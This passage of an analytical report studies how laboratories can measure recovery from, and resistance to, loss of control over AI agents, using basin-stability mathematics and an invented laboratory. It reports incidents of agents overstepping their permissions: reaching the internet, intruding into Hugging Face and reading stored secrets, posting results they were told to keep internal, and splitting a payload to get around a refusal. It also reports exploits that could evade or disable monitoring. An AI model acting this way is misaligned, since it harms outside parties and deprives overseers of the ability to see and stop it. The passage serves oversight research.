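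The September run ended about 2.5 hours after the alert. Control Room would have shortened that time, but it is hard to say by how much. If the reviewer had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, the run could have ended in under four minutes. However, OpenAI wrote that the run's failure to stop automatically led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Some of the 2.5 hours therefore went on deciding whether to stop the run, and a faster way to stop runs doesn't speed up that decision. Control Room may also help with the decision, since OpenAI has connected it to monitors that can trigger a stop automatically.

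The choice of when to start timing matters far more for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July, which was 11.7 days after the outside access of 8 July. If Control Room had existed and someone had used it the moment the alert arrived, it would have cut those 11.7 days by about 2 percent.

Even "onset" has several possible dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the start of the activities leading up to the breach in May, the heart of the attack from 8 July and its peak between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's log allows more exact times:

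| Clock starts at | Time until the stop began on 19 July |
|---|---|
| First message between agents in separate runs, 12 May | 68 days |
| Outside access after the rebuild, 8 July | 11.7 days |
| First confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 8.5 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 5.6 hours |

The right starting point depends on which deviation an analyst wants to measure. To measure how long agents were outside their permissions, the analyst should start in May, or on 8 July if the rebuild counts as a return. To measure harm to outsiders, the start should be 11 July. The alert is the right start only for judging the people on call. It is also the easiest time for a company to take from its own records, and it gives by far the shortest result.

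If the clock starts at the alert, managers who reward staff for fast responses may also encourage slower detection. Staff can shorten the reported time from alert to stop by setting the monitor to alert only when a case is obvious, because obvious cases need little investigation.

During the 5.6 hours before the stop began, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. The end of the stop is less clear than its beginning. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using that family of models was shut down, but it then found another saved version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. The stop therefore took about ten days to finish.

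### Whether detection is the slowest stage

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that detection is now the weak point. In Verma's account, laboratories moved quickly to lock things down after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and people can't contain or control what they can't see.

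Two of the four incidents fit this well. In the OpenAI incident, detection accounted for 98 percent of the time between the outside access of 8 July and the first stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, so its responders had no part in ending it. At the UK AI Security Institute, detection may have taken up to three days, while containment took about an hour.

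In the other two incidents, most of the known delay came after the alert rather than before it, while people were deciding whether to stop the job or finding a way to do it. In June the alert came within about a day, and in September a person had seen it within three minutes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both kinds of failure at OpenAI, which missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

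The boundary between detecting a problem and responding to it is blurred, because an organisation can notice something without the right people knowing. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant those exchanges were. If detection means that anyone noticed, OpenAI detected the problem in May and took about six weeks to act effectively. If it means that someone with the power to stop the agents understood the problem, detection took far longer. The second definition is better for measuring control, because a warning can't lead to a stop unless it reaches a decision-maker. It also extends Verma's complaint about the monitors to how people pass on warnings.

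Four incidents are too few to settle which stage is usually slowest, and they are a biased sample because each was eventually noticed. The worst failures of detection are the incidents that nobody has found yet, and these can't appear in the table, so the record probably makes detection look better than it is. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the computing power this takes at 20 percent. But more monitoring shortens the delay only if it covers the activity that matters and someone acts on the alerts.

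### Missing incidents and misleading averages

The same bias distorts any average return time. An incident that nobody detects has no recorded end, so the average usually omits it. A review on 18 July of OpenAI's past recoveries would have omitted the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company didn't yet know its agents were involved.

Averages also hide a rare long incident among many short ones. Suppose Tarn has 60 incidents in a year and the monitor detects 50 of them. Staff end 49 of those after ten minutes each, and the other runs for five days. The ten that the monitor misses run for 30 days each before an outside audit finds them.

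| Incidents counted | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 49 short ones | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All 50 that Tarn detected | 10 minutes | 2.6 hours | 5 days |
| All 60 | 10 minutes | 5.1 days | 30 days |

Before the audit, Tarn would report a mean of 2.6 hours, although none of its incidents lasted close to 2.6 hours. A laboratory where every incident took that long would have the same mean, but it would need to speed up its ordinary response. Tarn needs to find out what went wrong in one incident, which accounts for 94 percent of the total duration of its detected incidents. The median alone is no better, since it stays at ten minutes in every row.

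An accurate record may be too short to include a laboratory's worst failures. If one detected incident in 50 runs for days and the rest last ten minutes, a laboratory that has had 30 incidents has a 55 percent chance of never having seen a long one. Its mean and longest times would then both be ten minutes.

The audit raises Tarn's mean from 2.6 hours to 5.1 days without making its control any worse. A laboratory that improves its monitor could also see its mean rise as it finds old incidents, and judging it by the mean would penalize it for finding them. One remedy is to stage harmless incidents at known times and count how many the monitor catches. Tarn could then estimate how many real incidents it misses, provided the staged ones are about as hard to notice.

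Published incidents are an even poorer basis for an average than a laboratory's internal log, because companies choose what to publish. On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or unauthorized AI behaviour and cautioned that they didn't indicate how often it occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. How OpenAI classifies an incident also affects when the public hears of it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it a day after it began investigating, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It handled its agents' use of a German wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued something its developers didn't intend. An average based only on security incidents would therefore omit the wiki case. OpenAI said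 that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

### Effects that outlast the stop

A stop ends the agents' actions, but their effects can continue. CIOL notes that a job's underlying process may keep running after Control Room cuts it off, although it can get no more output from the model. A program that an agent had already started could therefore continue without the agent. Material that agents leave behind can also help start the next incident. On 19 July, agents in a separate run used material left by earlier runs.

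Some effects can't be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited the idea, including one from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The leak did little harm and may even have helped the contest, but closing the post couldn't make anyone forget what was in it. The same would be true of a dangerous design or a stolen password, though the owner could change the password.

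The Hugging Face intrusion had both reversible and irreversible effects. Hugging Face could replace credentials and repair its systems, and The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece, puts the rebuilding at roughly a third of the company's infrastructure. The agents had also downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI can delete its copies, but that doesn't undo the disclosure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case at the other extreme, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, so deleting the scripts would have left nothing to undo.

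Tarn would therefore need two return times for each incident, one for the agents' activity and one for its effects. The second has no finite value when an effect is permanent, so one such incident makes the mean meaningless. The median is still usable as long as staff fully reverse the effects of more than half the incidents. If Tarn reversed the effects of 45 of its 50 detected incidents within a day, it could truthfully report a median of less than a day, but it should also state that the effects of the other five have not been reversed and may never be.

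## Measuring how large a shock control can absorb

How large a shock control can absorb depends on where the edge of the basin lies. Mathematicians measure this in several ways, and *Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) formally defines the main ones.

Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory with 1,000 agents, loses control once 60 of them act outside their permissions at the same time, and that 20 are doing so now. Four measures of this basin give very different figures.

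| Measure | Definition | Tarn's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the edge | The shortest distance from the present state to the edge | 40 agents |
| Minimal critical shock | The shortest distance from the usual state to the edge | 60 agents |
| Basin volume | The share of a chosen range of states that lies inside the basin | 6% of the range from 0 to 1,000 agents |
| Basin stability | The probability that the system returns after a shock drawn from a stated distribution | 99.8% |

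The distance to the edge changes with every incident and formalizes what Walker and colleagues call precariousness. The minimal critical shock is measured from the usual state, so a passing incident doesn't affect it. Basin volume depends heavily on the chosen range, and 6 percent looks alarming here only because the range includes the case where every agent goes astray at once.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed basin stability because they considered the traditional method, which studies very small deviations, too local to show how stable a state is. Their measure weights each state by how likely a shock is to push the system there:

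S = ∫_B ρ(x) dx

where B is the basin and ρ is the probability density of the states that shocks lead to. PIK, a German climate research institute, illustrated the idea with power grids. Real grids look more regular than earlier theory had led researchers to expect, and basin stability suggests a reason. In a more regular grid, the state in which the whole grid runs in step has a far larger basin.

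Tarn's basin stability of 99.8 percent assumes that burst sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 agents. With a mean of 30, it drops to 86 percent, although the edge hasn't moved. Anyone who reports a basin stability therefore also has to state the distribution.

These definitions treat a shock as a sudden jump in the system's state, which fits a burst of unauthorized activity. A monitor failure acts gradually, so Tarn should measure its distance to the edge as the number of hours it can go without a monitor before reaching it.

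### Why direction matters

Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, points out that a basin can extend without limit in one direction and only a short way in another. Its width or area is then infinite, but a small push in the wrong direction is enough to move the system out of it. Tarn's staff might cope with any number of agents that run past their time limits, yet lose control to a single agent that can change the monitor's settings. Meyer suggests measuring the distance to the basin's edge in the direction of a particular disturbance, or the shortest distance in any direction people anticipate.

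Krakovská and colleagues give an equation that shows how far the measures can disagree:

dx/dt = x(x − 1/ε)(x + ε)

The usual state is x = 0, and the edges of its basin lie at −ε and 1/ε. Reducing ε moves the upper edge farther from 0 and the lower edge closer to it. The figures below follow from the equation.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | −0.5 and 2 | −0.1 and 10 |
| Return rate after small shocks | 1 | 1 |
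| Width of the basin | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Minimal critical shock | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Basin volume, range −1 to 1 | 75% | 55% |
| Basin volume, range −1 to 10 | 23% | 92% |

Close to x = 0 the equation is approximately dx/dt = −x, so small deviations shrink at the same rate whatever ε is. Timing recoveries from very small shocks therefore can't distinguish the two systems. Yet it takes a smaller shock to tip the system with the wider basin than to tip the other, and their ranking by basin volume reverses when the volume is measured over a longer range of states.

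The systems' ranking by minimal critical shock can also reverse. If only positive shocks can occur, the nearest edge that matters is at 2 in one system and at 10 in the other. In *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) define the minimal critical shock using only shocks that have some chance of happening, and set it to infinity if the system returns from all of them. For oversight, the usefulness of this restriction depends on how well people judge which shocks can happen.

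### Accidents and aimed shocks

Basin stability is the better measure for accidents, as long as people know roughly how often accidents of each size occur. If Tarn has 200 bursts a year and each has a 0.25 percent chance of causing a loss of control, the laboratory should expect to lose control about once every two years. Managers can compare that risk with the cost of reducing it. They can't calculate the risk from the minimal critical shock, because it doesn't measure how often a shock of 60 agents occurs.

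Basin stability can be badly misleading if an agent chooses the disturbance. If one possible shock in 10,000 would defeat Tarn's staff, basin stability is 99.99 percent, but an agent that finds that shock can use it every time. The minimal critical shock suits this case better because it measures the basin at its weakest point. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) calls this point the "thinnest site" of the basin and presents an algorithm that finds both the point and the most dangerous direction for a shock.

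An agent that searches for a way past a restriction to finish its task can aim a shock without wanting to escape control. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI agent that was refused access and tried several ways around the refusal. It split the construction of a payload into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic, then switched to a permitted approach. Random samples of ordinary mistakes would seldom include such a sequence.

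*How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) compared the two kinds of measure in a model of a wagon held by a spring in front of a magnet. Lundström gradually weakened the spring and tested 1,000 random disturbances at each stiffness. The share of disturbances from which the wagon returned stayed high until just before the spring became too weak to hold it. The least energy needed to send the wagon into the magnet fell steadily, so it gave a much earlier warning.

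The choice of energy as the unit mattered because a disturbance can displace the wagon or set it moving, and there is no obvious way to add metres to metres per second. Lundström also tried a plain geometric distance that treated displacement and speed alike. In a version where the spring broke above a certain speed, that distance hardly changed until just before the failure, while the energy figure still fell steadily. Oversight has the same difficulty, since ten unauthorized agents and three absent staff have no common unit. For aimed shocks, the nearest counterpart to energy may be the effort or access an agent would need to cause each shock. If nobody can estimate that, Tarn should report a separate limit for each direction.

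Either measure may give no warning of a collapse. Morr and colleagues tracked both in a predator-prey model while changing the prey's growth. The minimal critical shock showed no clear trend before the populations collapsed, and basin stability dropped suddenly to zero only at the collapse.

Both measures also assume a single shock with time to recover afterwards. Meyer notes that speed of return matters for ecological resilience when shocks repeat, because the system may still be displaced when the next one arrives. Suppose that bursts of 36 agents hit Tarn every ten minutes, and that a deviation there has a half-life of ten minutes. The count peaks at 36, then 54, then 63, so the third burst takes it past the edge at 60. If the half-life were five minutes, the count would never exceed 48, and the laboratory could absorb the same bursts however long they continued.

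### What samples and drills can establish

To estimate basin stability, an analyst draws N shocks from the distribution, applies each to the system in its usual state and counts how many it returns from. If the share that return is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

If Tarn simulates 100 bursts and regains control after 90 of them, p is 0.90 and the standard error is 0.03, which puts the true figure between roughly 84 and 96 percent. With 10,000 bursts and the same share, the standard error would be 0.003. Morr and colleagues used 100,000 starting points for every setting of their models. The formula doesn't include the number of variables in the system, so a complicated system doesn't need more samples for the same precision, although each one may take longer to simulate.

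The minimal critical shock is harder to estimate. Morr and colleagues warn that the number of samples needed to map the basin grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sampling can also make the system look safer than it is, but never less safe, because it finds only the smallest harmful shock tested, and a smaller one may exist.

The formula for the standard error fails when every trial succeeds, because it gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty. A laboratory's drills are likely to all succeed, since it can't stage many and most laboratories will recover from most drills. The analyst can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be and still plausibly produce no failures. If staff fail in a share f of drills, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 5 percent and n at 59, that chance is 4.85 percent. After 59 drills without a failure, Tarn can therefore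 say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent.

| Drills without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even after 59 drills, the 5 percent limit allows up to one lost laboratory in every 20 shocks. It also applies only to shocks like those in the drills. If every drill involved ten agents on a weekday morning, Tarn has learned nothing about shocks involving 50 agents at night. If one in 10,000 possible shocks is fatal, 59 random drills have a 0.6 percent chance of including one.

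The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and that nothing important changes between them. At one drill a week, 59 drills would take more than a year. Tarn's specification requires a new measurement whenever the AI model, the permissions or the staffing changes, and at least one of these would probably change during the series, making the early results out of date. Staff may also improve with practice, or try harder because they know someone is watching.

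### A stepped stress test

Random drills are an inefficient way to find the point at which control fails because most will be too small to reach it. A laboratory can search more directly by increasing the shock until its staff fail. The following example procedure uses the time and cost limits that the laboratory wrote down beforehand.

1. List the directions from which a shock could come, such as simultaneous incidents, lost monitors, absent staff and the withdrawal of AI tools on which staff rely.
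2. Choose one direction, start with a small shock and roughly double it each time, keeping everything else the same.
3. Record the largest shock from which staff regained control within the limits, and the first from which they did not.
4. Repeat the trials near that point, since staff may succeed once by luck.
5. Combine shocks from different directions.

A missing monitor or an absent colleague doesn't put any agent outside its permissions, so these trials also need a standard incident. Tarn uses ten unauthorized agents. Its invented results are as follows.

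| Direction | Steps tried | Largest shock recovered from | First shock not recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous incidents | 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents | 40 agents | 80 agents |
| Monitor down, with 10 agents | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Staff absent, with 10 agents | 3, 6, 9 and 11 of the 12 | 9 | 11 |
| AI tools withdrawn, with 10 agents | A quarter, half and all of the tools | All | None found |

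Tarn's staff now know that the edge for simultaneous incidents lies between 40 and 80, but not that it is at 60. Trials at 50 and 70 would narrow the range. The last row shows a direction without an edge, of the kind Meyer describes, because Tarn can't withdraw more than all its tools. That direction might still have an edge with 40 agents instead of ten.

The test finds the smallest shock from which staff don't recover in time, which Lundström treats as a separate measure. It can be smaller than the minimal critical shock but not larger, because a system that never recovers also misses every deadline. If Tarn's staff would have dealt with the 80 agents in 30 hours instead of the permitted 24, the minimal critical shock is larger than it appears from the table.

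Shocks can multiply each other's effects, so a laboratory that tests each kind of shock alone could greatly overestimate what it can absorb. Suppose that the number of agents acting without authorization doubles every four hours while the monitor is down. In an eight-hour outage, Tarn's staff recover if 10 agents grow to 40, but not if 20 grow to 80, even though Tarn passed separate tests with 20 agents and with an eight-hour outage.

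Drilling every combination is impractical. Four directions with five sizes each give 625 combinations, and 59 drills of each would total 36,875. Tarn could simulate all 625 and stage drills only for the few that look most dangerous.

The procedure also assumes that larger shocks are harder to handle, which is not always true. If Tarn's monitor alerts staff only when at least five agents go astray together, a burst of 40 gets an immediate response, while a burst of three can spread unnoticed for days. Surviving a burst of 40 would then be no evidence that Tarn can survive a burst of three. The test should therefore include shocks just below each alarm threshold, particularly if an agent could learn where the thresholds are.

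### Finding the edge without crossing it

The only certain way to find the edge is to cross it, but no laboratory should lose control of its agents to learn how many agents it takes to cross it. Several methods can provide information about the edge without a loss of control.

Tarn can use harmless programs in place of misbehaving agents. The programs would imitate unauthorized activity, spread at a set rate and shut down on a signal that only the organisers can send. If staff fail to regain control, the shock has exceeded the limit of what they can absorb, and the organisers end the exercise without any real loss. However, scripted programs don't adapt to what staff do, so the limit may be lower against capable agents.

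A scaled-down copy of the laboratory, on an isolated network, could use real agents. But not everything shrinks in proportion. Tarn has one monitor and 12 on-call staff, so a copy one tenth the size would need a tenth of a monitor and 1.2 people. Large incidents also bring coordination problems that small ones don't. Even if staff in the copy can handle six agents, the full laboratory may not be able to handle 60.

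Climate scientists face a harder version of the problem because they can't run tipping experiments on the Earth. Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020), in *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model*, simulated five parts of the climate system that may have tipping points, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. They didn't know the exact temperature thresholds or how strongly the parts affect one another, so they varied these across more than 3.5 billion simulations. Beyond 4°C of warming, the states with the largest basin volume were those in which four or all five parts had tipped.

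A laboratory could copy the method of varying the uncertain numbers, but this doesn't remove doubts about the model's structure. Wunderling and colleagues left out the detailed physical processes and gave every part of the climate an equation that already contains a tipping point. Their simulations could therefore show how large the basins are if tipping points exist, but not that tipping points exist. Likewise, a model of Tarn in which unauthorized activity outpaces the staff will have an edge because its builders assumed one. Small and medium-sized drills can at least show whether the model's predictions are right within the range that Tarn can safely test.

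A laboratory can also settle for a lower bound. If Tarn has recovered from 40 stray agents, its limit in that direction was at least 40 under that day's conditions. A mathematical proof can give a stronger lower bound. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) discusses methods based on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can be shown to fall continually as the system returns. These methods are conservative, meaning that the true basin is at least as large as the part they prove safe. Tarn could apply a simple version by showing that, at every count of stray agents up to 50, staff stop agents faster than new ones go astray. The count must then fall from any starting point up to 50, and Tarn doesn't need to know what happens at higher counts.

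Ordinary records might also help show how large a shock control can absorb. *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (2021) addresses how to estimate this kind of stability from a system's recorded behaviour. The main obstacle for oversight is that the records lack large shocks.

When none of these is practical, a laboratory may have to use a proxy, such as spare response capacity, which it can track every week. If Tarn's staff can stop at most 20 agents an hour and routine incidents take up five of those, they have 15 an hour to spare. A drop to three would be a reason to worry even if no incident had gone badly. But spare capacity alone doesn't determine how large a shock control can absorb, because that also depends on how fast unauthorized activity spreads. A laboratory with little spare capacity might be safer than one with plenty if only the second has agents that can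 affect one another.

### What monitoring coverage shows

Another proxy is coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor can see. Outside evaluators have estimated it at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, each sent one employee there for three weeks from 21 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's alert about the Hugging Face intrusion. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the exercise mainly aimed to estimate coverage and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal code and to the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

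CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater strength. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) says that this range covers traffic through one interface, the Responses API, and is substantially uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 percent. In March, SecurityBrief New Zealand had reported OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1 percent of traffic lay outside its monitoring of coding agents. The three figures cover different traffic at different times, so they don't necessarily contradict one another, but a reader who saw only one could get a very different impression of OpenAI's monitoring.

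Eligible traffic is traffic that the monitor could examine. The monitor may still miss a problem in it, and staff may miss or dismiss the alert. Suppose the monitor detects 80 percent of the serious incidents in eligible traffic and staff act in time on 90 percent of those. If coverage is 75 to 94 percent and incidents are spread evenly over the traffic, the monitor and staff together would stop 54 to 68 percent of serious incidents.

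For some accidents, it is reasonable to assume that unmonitored actions are spread evenly, but this is a poor assumption for aimed shocks. If each of an agent's actions had a separate 25 percent chance of going unseen, the chance that ten in a row went unseen would be about one in a million. But if the unmonitored quarter consists of particular agents or routes, an agent in that quarter can take any number of actions unseen. The minimal critical shock can therefore be very small even when average coverage is high.

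Coverage also doesn't measure the size of an incident. A monitor with full coverage could raise 500 correct alerts at once, and a staff of 12 might be unable to handle them. Another laboratory might have patchy monitoring but give its agents such narrow permissions that an incident would be easy to undo even if it went unnoticed for a long time. Higher coverage probably widens the basin in most laboratories, because staff catch incidents before they grow, but the percentage alone doesn't show by how much.

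The weaknesses the evaluators found are better evidence of width than the percentage is. CNA reports an exploit with which agents could have kept hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, a way for Codex agents to bypass safety restrictions and do anything the user running them could do, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Among shocks that remove monitoring, the smallest one that would keep overseers from seeing what agents do might thus have been a single changed setting. Whether OpenAI would also have lost control depends on its other means of noticing and stopping agents.

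Outsiders can't check much of this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Rein and Kaufman add that they assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, not changes then under way. To measure width with such an audit, evaluators would have to stage larger and larger incidents that exploit the weaknesses, until OpenAI's staff could no longer regain control.

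## A worked example of fast recovery close to the edge

A laboratory can clear up every ordinary incident within minutes and still be close to losing control. A small illustrative model lets us calculate how this happens. Its numbers are invented and separate from Tarn's.

Let x be the number of agents acting outside their permissions. Unauthorized activity spreads, for instance because agents pass on a stolen access key, and each unauthorized agent draws in others at a rate a. Staff stop each agent at a rate k as long as there are few of them, which removes kx agents an hour. However many there are, staff can't remove more than M an hour, which is their response capacity. The number therefore changes at the rate

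dx/dt = ax − min(kx, M)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities and k is greater than a.

While x is below M/k, staff have capacity to spare and the equation becomes dx/dt = −(k − a)x. Small bursts shrink exponentially, and the return rate is k − a. Above M/k, staff are working at full capacity and the equation becomes dx/dt = ax − M. The number then falls if ax is less than M and rises if ax is more than M, so the edge is at

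x = M/a

The edge does not depend on the speed k as long as k is greater than a. The edge then always lies in the range where staff are at full capacity, and k has no effect there. If k were not greater than a, even a single agent would draw in others faster than staff could stop them. Similarly, Johansson's lecture notes on control theory point out that a machine's control system runs in open loop once its actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands, has reached its limit. Larger commands from the controller then have no effect.

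### Same speed, different edges

Suppose a is 1 per hour, so unchecked activity doubles every 42 minutes, and M is 100 agents per hour. If k is 5 per hour, the half-life of a small burst is ln 2 / 4 hours, or 10.4 minutes. Raising k to 20 per hour cuts the half-life to 2.2 minutes, but the edge stays at 100 agents.

Working four times as fast would usually let staff handle more agents, but not if the team shrinks to a quarter of its size. Suppose each responder deals with one agent at a time. Twenty responders who each stop five agents an hour have a capacity of 100 agents an hour, and so do five responders who each stop 20. A laboratory that buys better tools and then cuts its team from twenty to five will recover from small incidents much faster, but its edge will not move. If it buys the tools and keeps all twenty responders, its capacity rises to 400 and its edge moves to 400 agents.

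| | a | k | M | Half-life of a small burst | Edge | Chance that a burst exceeds the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty slow responders | 1 | 5 | 100 | 10.4 minutes | 100 | 0.7% |
| Five fast responders | 1 | 20 | 100 | 2.2 minutes | 100 | 0.7% |
| Twenty fast responders | 1 | 20 | 400 | 2.2 minutes | 400 | Below 0.001% |
| Five fast responders, faster spread | 2 | 20 | 100 | 2.3 minutes | 50 | 8.2% |

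The last column assumes that burst sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 agents, so the chance that a burst exceeds the edge is e^(−edge/20).

The teams of five and twenty fast responders would have identical records for any burst of up to five agents, because every agent would get its own responder at once. Those records could not show which laboratory has its edge at 100 and which at 400, however many such incidents occurred.

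The bottom row shows how a laboratory can become much less safe while its recovery times hardly change. Suppose a new AI model is better at passing on workarounds, and a doubles from 1 to 2. The return rate drops from 19 to 18 per hour, or about 5 percent, which adds seven seconds to the half-life, a change few laboratories would notice. But the edge halves to 50 agents, and the share of bursts that exceed it rises from one in 148 to one in 12. With one burst a week, the laboratory would go from losing control about once in three years to about once in three months.

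Halving M instead of doubling a would also bring the edge down to 50, and the half-life of small bursts wouldn't change at all.

To find the edge, a laboratory therefore has to measure a and M, and it can't get either from ordinary recovery times. It can estimate a from growth before anyone responds. If the laboratory logs four unauthorized agents at one o'clock and eleven at two, a is ln(11/4), or about 1 per hour. It can observe M only when a burst is large enough to keep every responder busy, which for the team of five means more than five agents.

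### How return time depends on the size of the burst

Above M/k, the gap between the burst and the edge grows exponentially:

M/a − x(t) = (M/a − x₀)e^(at)

where x₀ is the size of the burst. A burst that starts close to the edge therefore moves away from it very slowly at first. The time until staff have spare capacity again, which happens when x reaches M/k, is

t = (1/a) ln[(M/a − M/k) / (M/a − x₀)]

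With a = 1, k = 20 and M = 100, this is ln[95 / (100 − x₀)] hours, and staff have spare capacity again when five agents are left.

| Size of the burst | Time until five agents are left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 minutes |
| 50 | 39 minutes |
| 90 | 2.3 hours |
| 99 | 4.6 hours |
| 101 | Never |

Getting from five agents to one takes another five minutes in each case but the last. A manager who knew only the half-life of 2.2 minutes and assumed it held for every burst would expect staff to bring 99 agents down to five in about nine minutes, but it takes them 29 times as long.

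The system recovers slowly from a burst of 99 agents but does not recover from a burst of 101. By the time the smaller burst has shrunk to five agents, the larger one has grown to 195. Staff would then have to remove more than 195 agents an hour to reverse the growth, although a capacity of 102 would have been enough at the start. In this model, the capacity needed to regain control rises with every hour beyond the edge, which is one way regaining control can become "extremely costly" before it becomes impossible.

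Working faster on each agent does little for large bursts. When k rises from 5 to 20, getting from ten agents down to five takes 3.2 minutes instead of 10.4, but getting from 99 down to five takes 4.6 hours instead of 4.7. The extra speed helps near the end, when few enough agents are left for staff to deal with all of them at once.

Lengthening the time limit also shows where the edge is in this model. Staff can bring a burst of up to 65 agents down to five within one hour, up to 87 within two hours and up to 98 within four, but they cannot bring a burst of 100 down to five in any length of time.

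### What a shorter delay can achieve

So far, staff have started work the moment a burst occurs. If nobody stops any agents for a time T, the burst first grows from x₀ to x₀e^(aT), and staff regain control only if it is still below M/a. The largest burst they can handle is therefore just under

(M/a)e^(−aT)

When a is 1 per hour, every 42 minutes of delay halves this figure. Speed affects both how large a shock the laboratory can absorb and how soon it recovers.

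Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI needed about 2.5 hours to stop an agent that got online in September. OpenAI's new Control Room is designed to stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. These two figures give an idea of the range of stopping times. The edges below come from applying them to the invented laboratory and are not estimates for OpenAI.

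| | No removals for 2.5 hours after detection | No removals for 35 seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detect the burst at once | 8 agents | 99 agents |
| The burst goes undetected for 3 hours first | 0.4 agents | 4.9 agents |

The faster stop multiplies the edge by about twelve in both rows. When detection is immediate, this raises the edge almost to the laboratory's limit of 100. When detection takes three hours, it raises the edge only to 4.9, and even an instant stop would raise it only to 5.

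With an edge of 0.4 agents, the laboratory can't cope with even one. A single agent left alone for 5.5 hours becomes 245, far more than staff can handle. With the faster stop, there are only 20 agents when staff begin, and they bring that down to five in about ten minutes. The faster stop is worth having even when detection is slow, but it would still fail against a burst of five agents.

September's incident resembles the top row more than the bottom one. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected it about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service. Other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The same article reports that an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later. Even activity that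 doubled only once a week would have grown more than 200-fold in that time.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The formula supports shortening the delay T, because its effect depends on the product aT, the delay measured against the speed of spread. Once T is close to zero, though, the only ways to raise the edge are to increase capacity or slow the spread.

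Some tools both shorten T and raise M. An automatic stop does this if one instruction can cut off a thousand jobs as easily as one, and the edge may then move a long way. How far it moves depends on whether the laboratory knows which jobs to stop. If people still have to identify each unauthorized agent, response capacity is only as high as the rate at which they can do so, however fast the switch is.

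### Budworm and birds

Ecologists used a similar model for the spruce budworm, the insect whose outbreaks Holling had described in 1973. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, the paper to which the note on return times is an appendix, took it from work that Ludwig, Jones and Holling had published in 1978. Birds eat more budworm when there are more of them, but only up to a limit:

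dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − βN²/(α² + N²)

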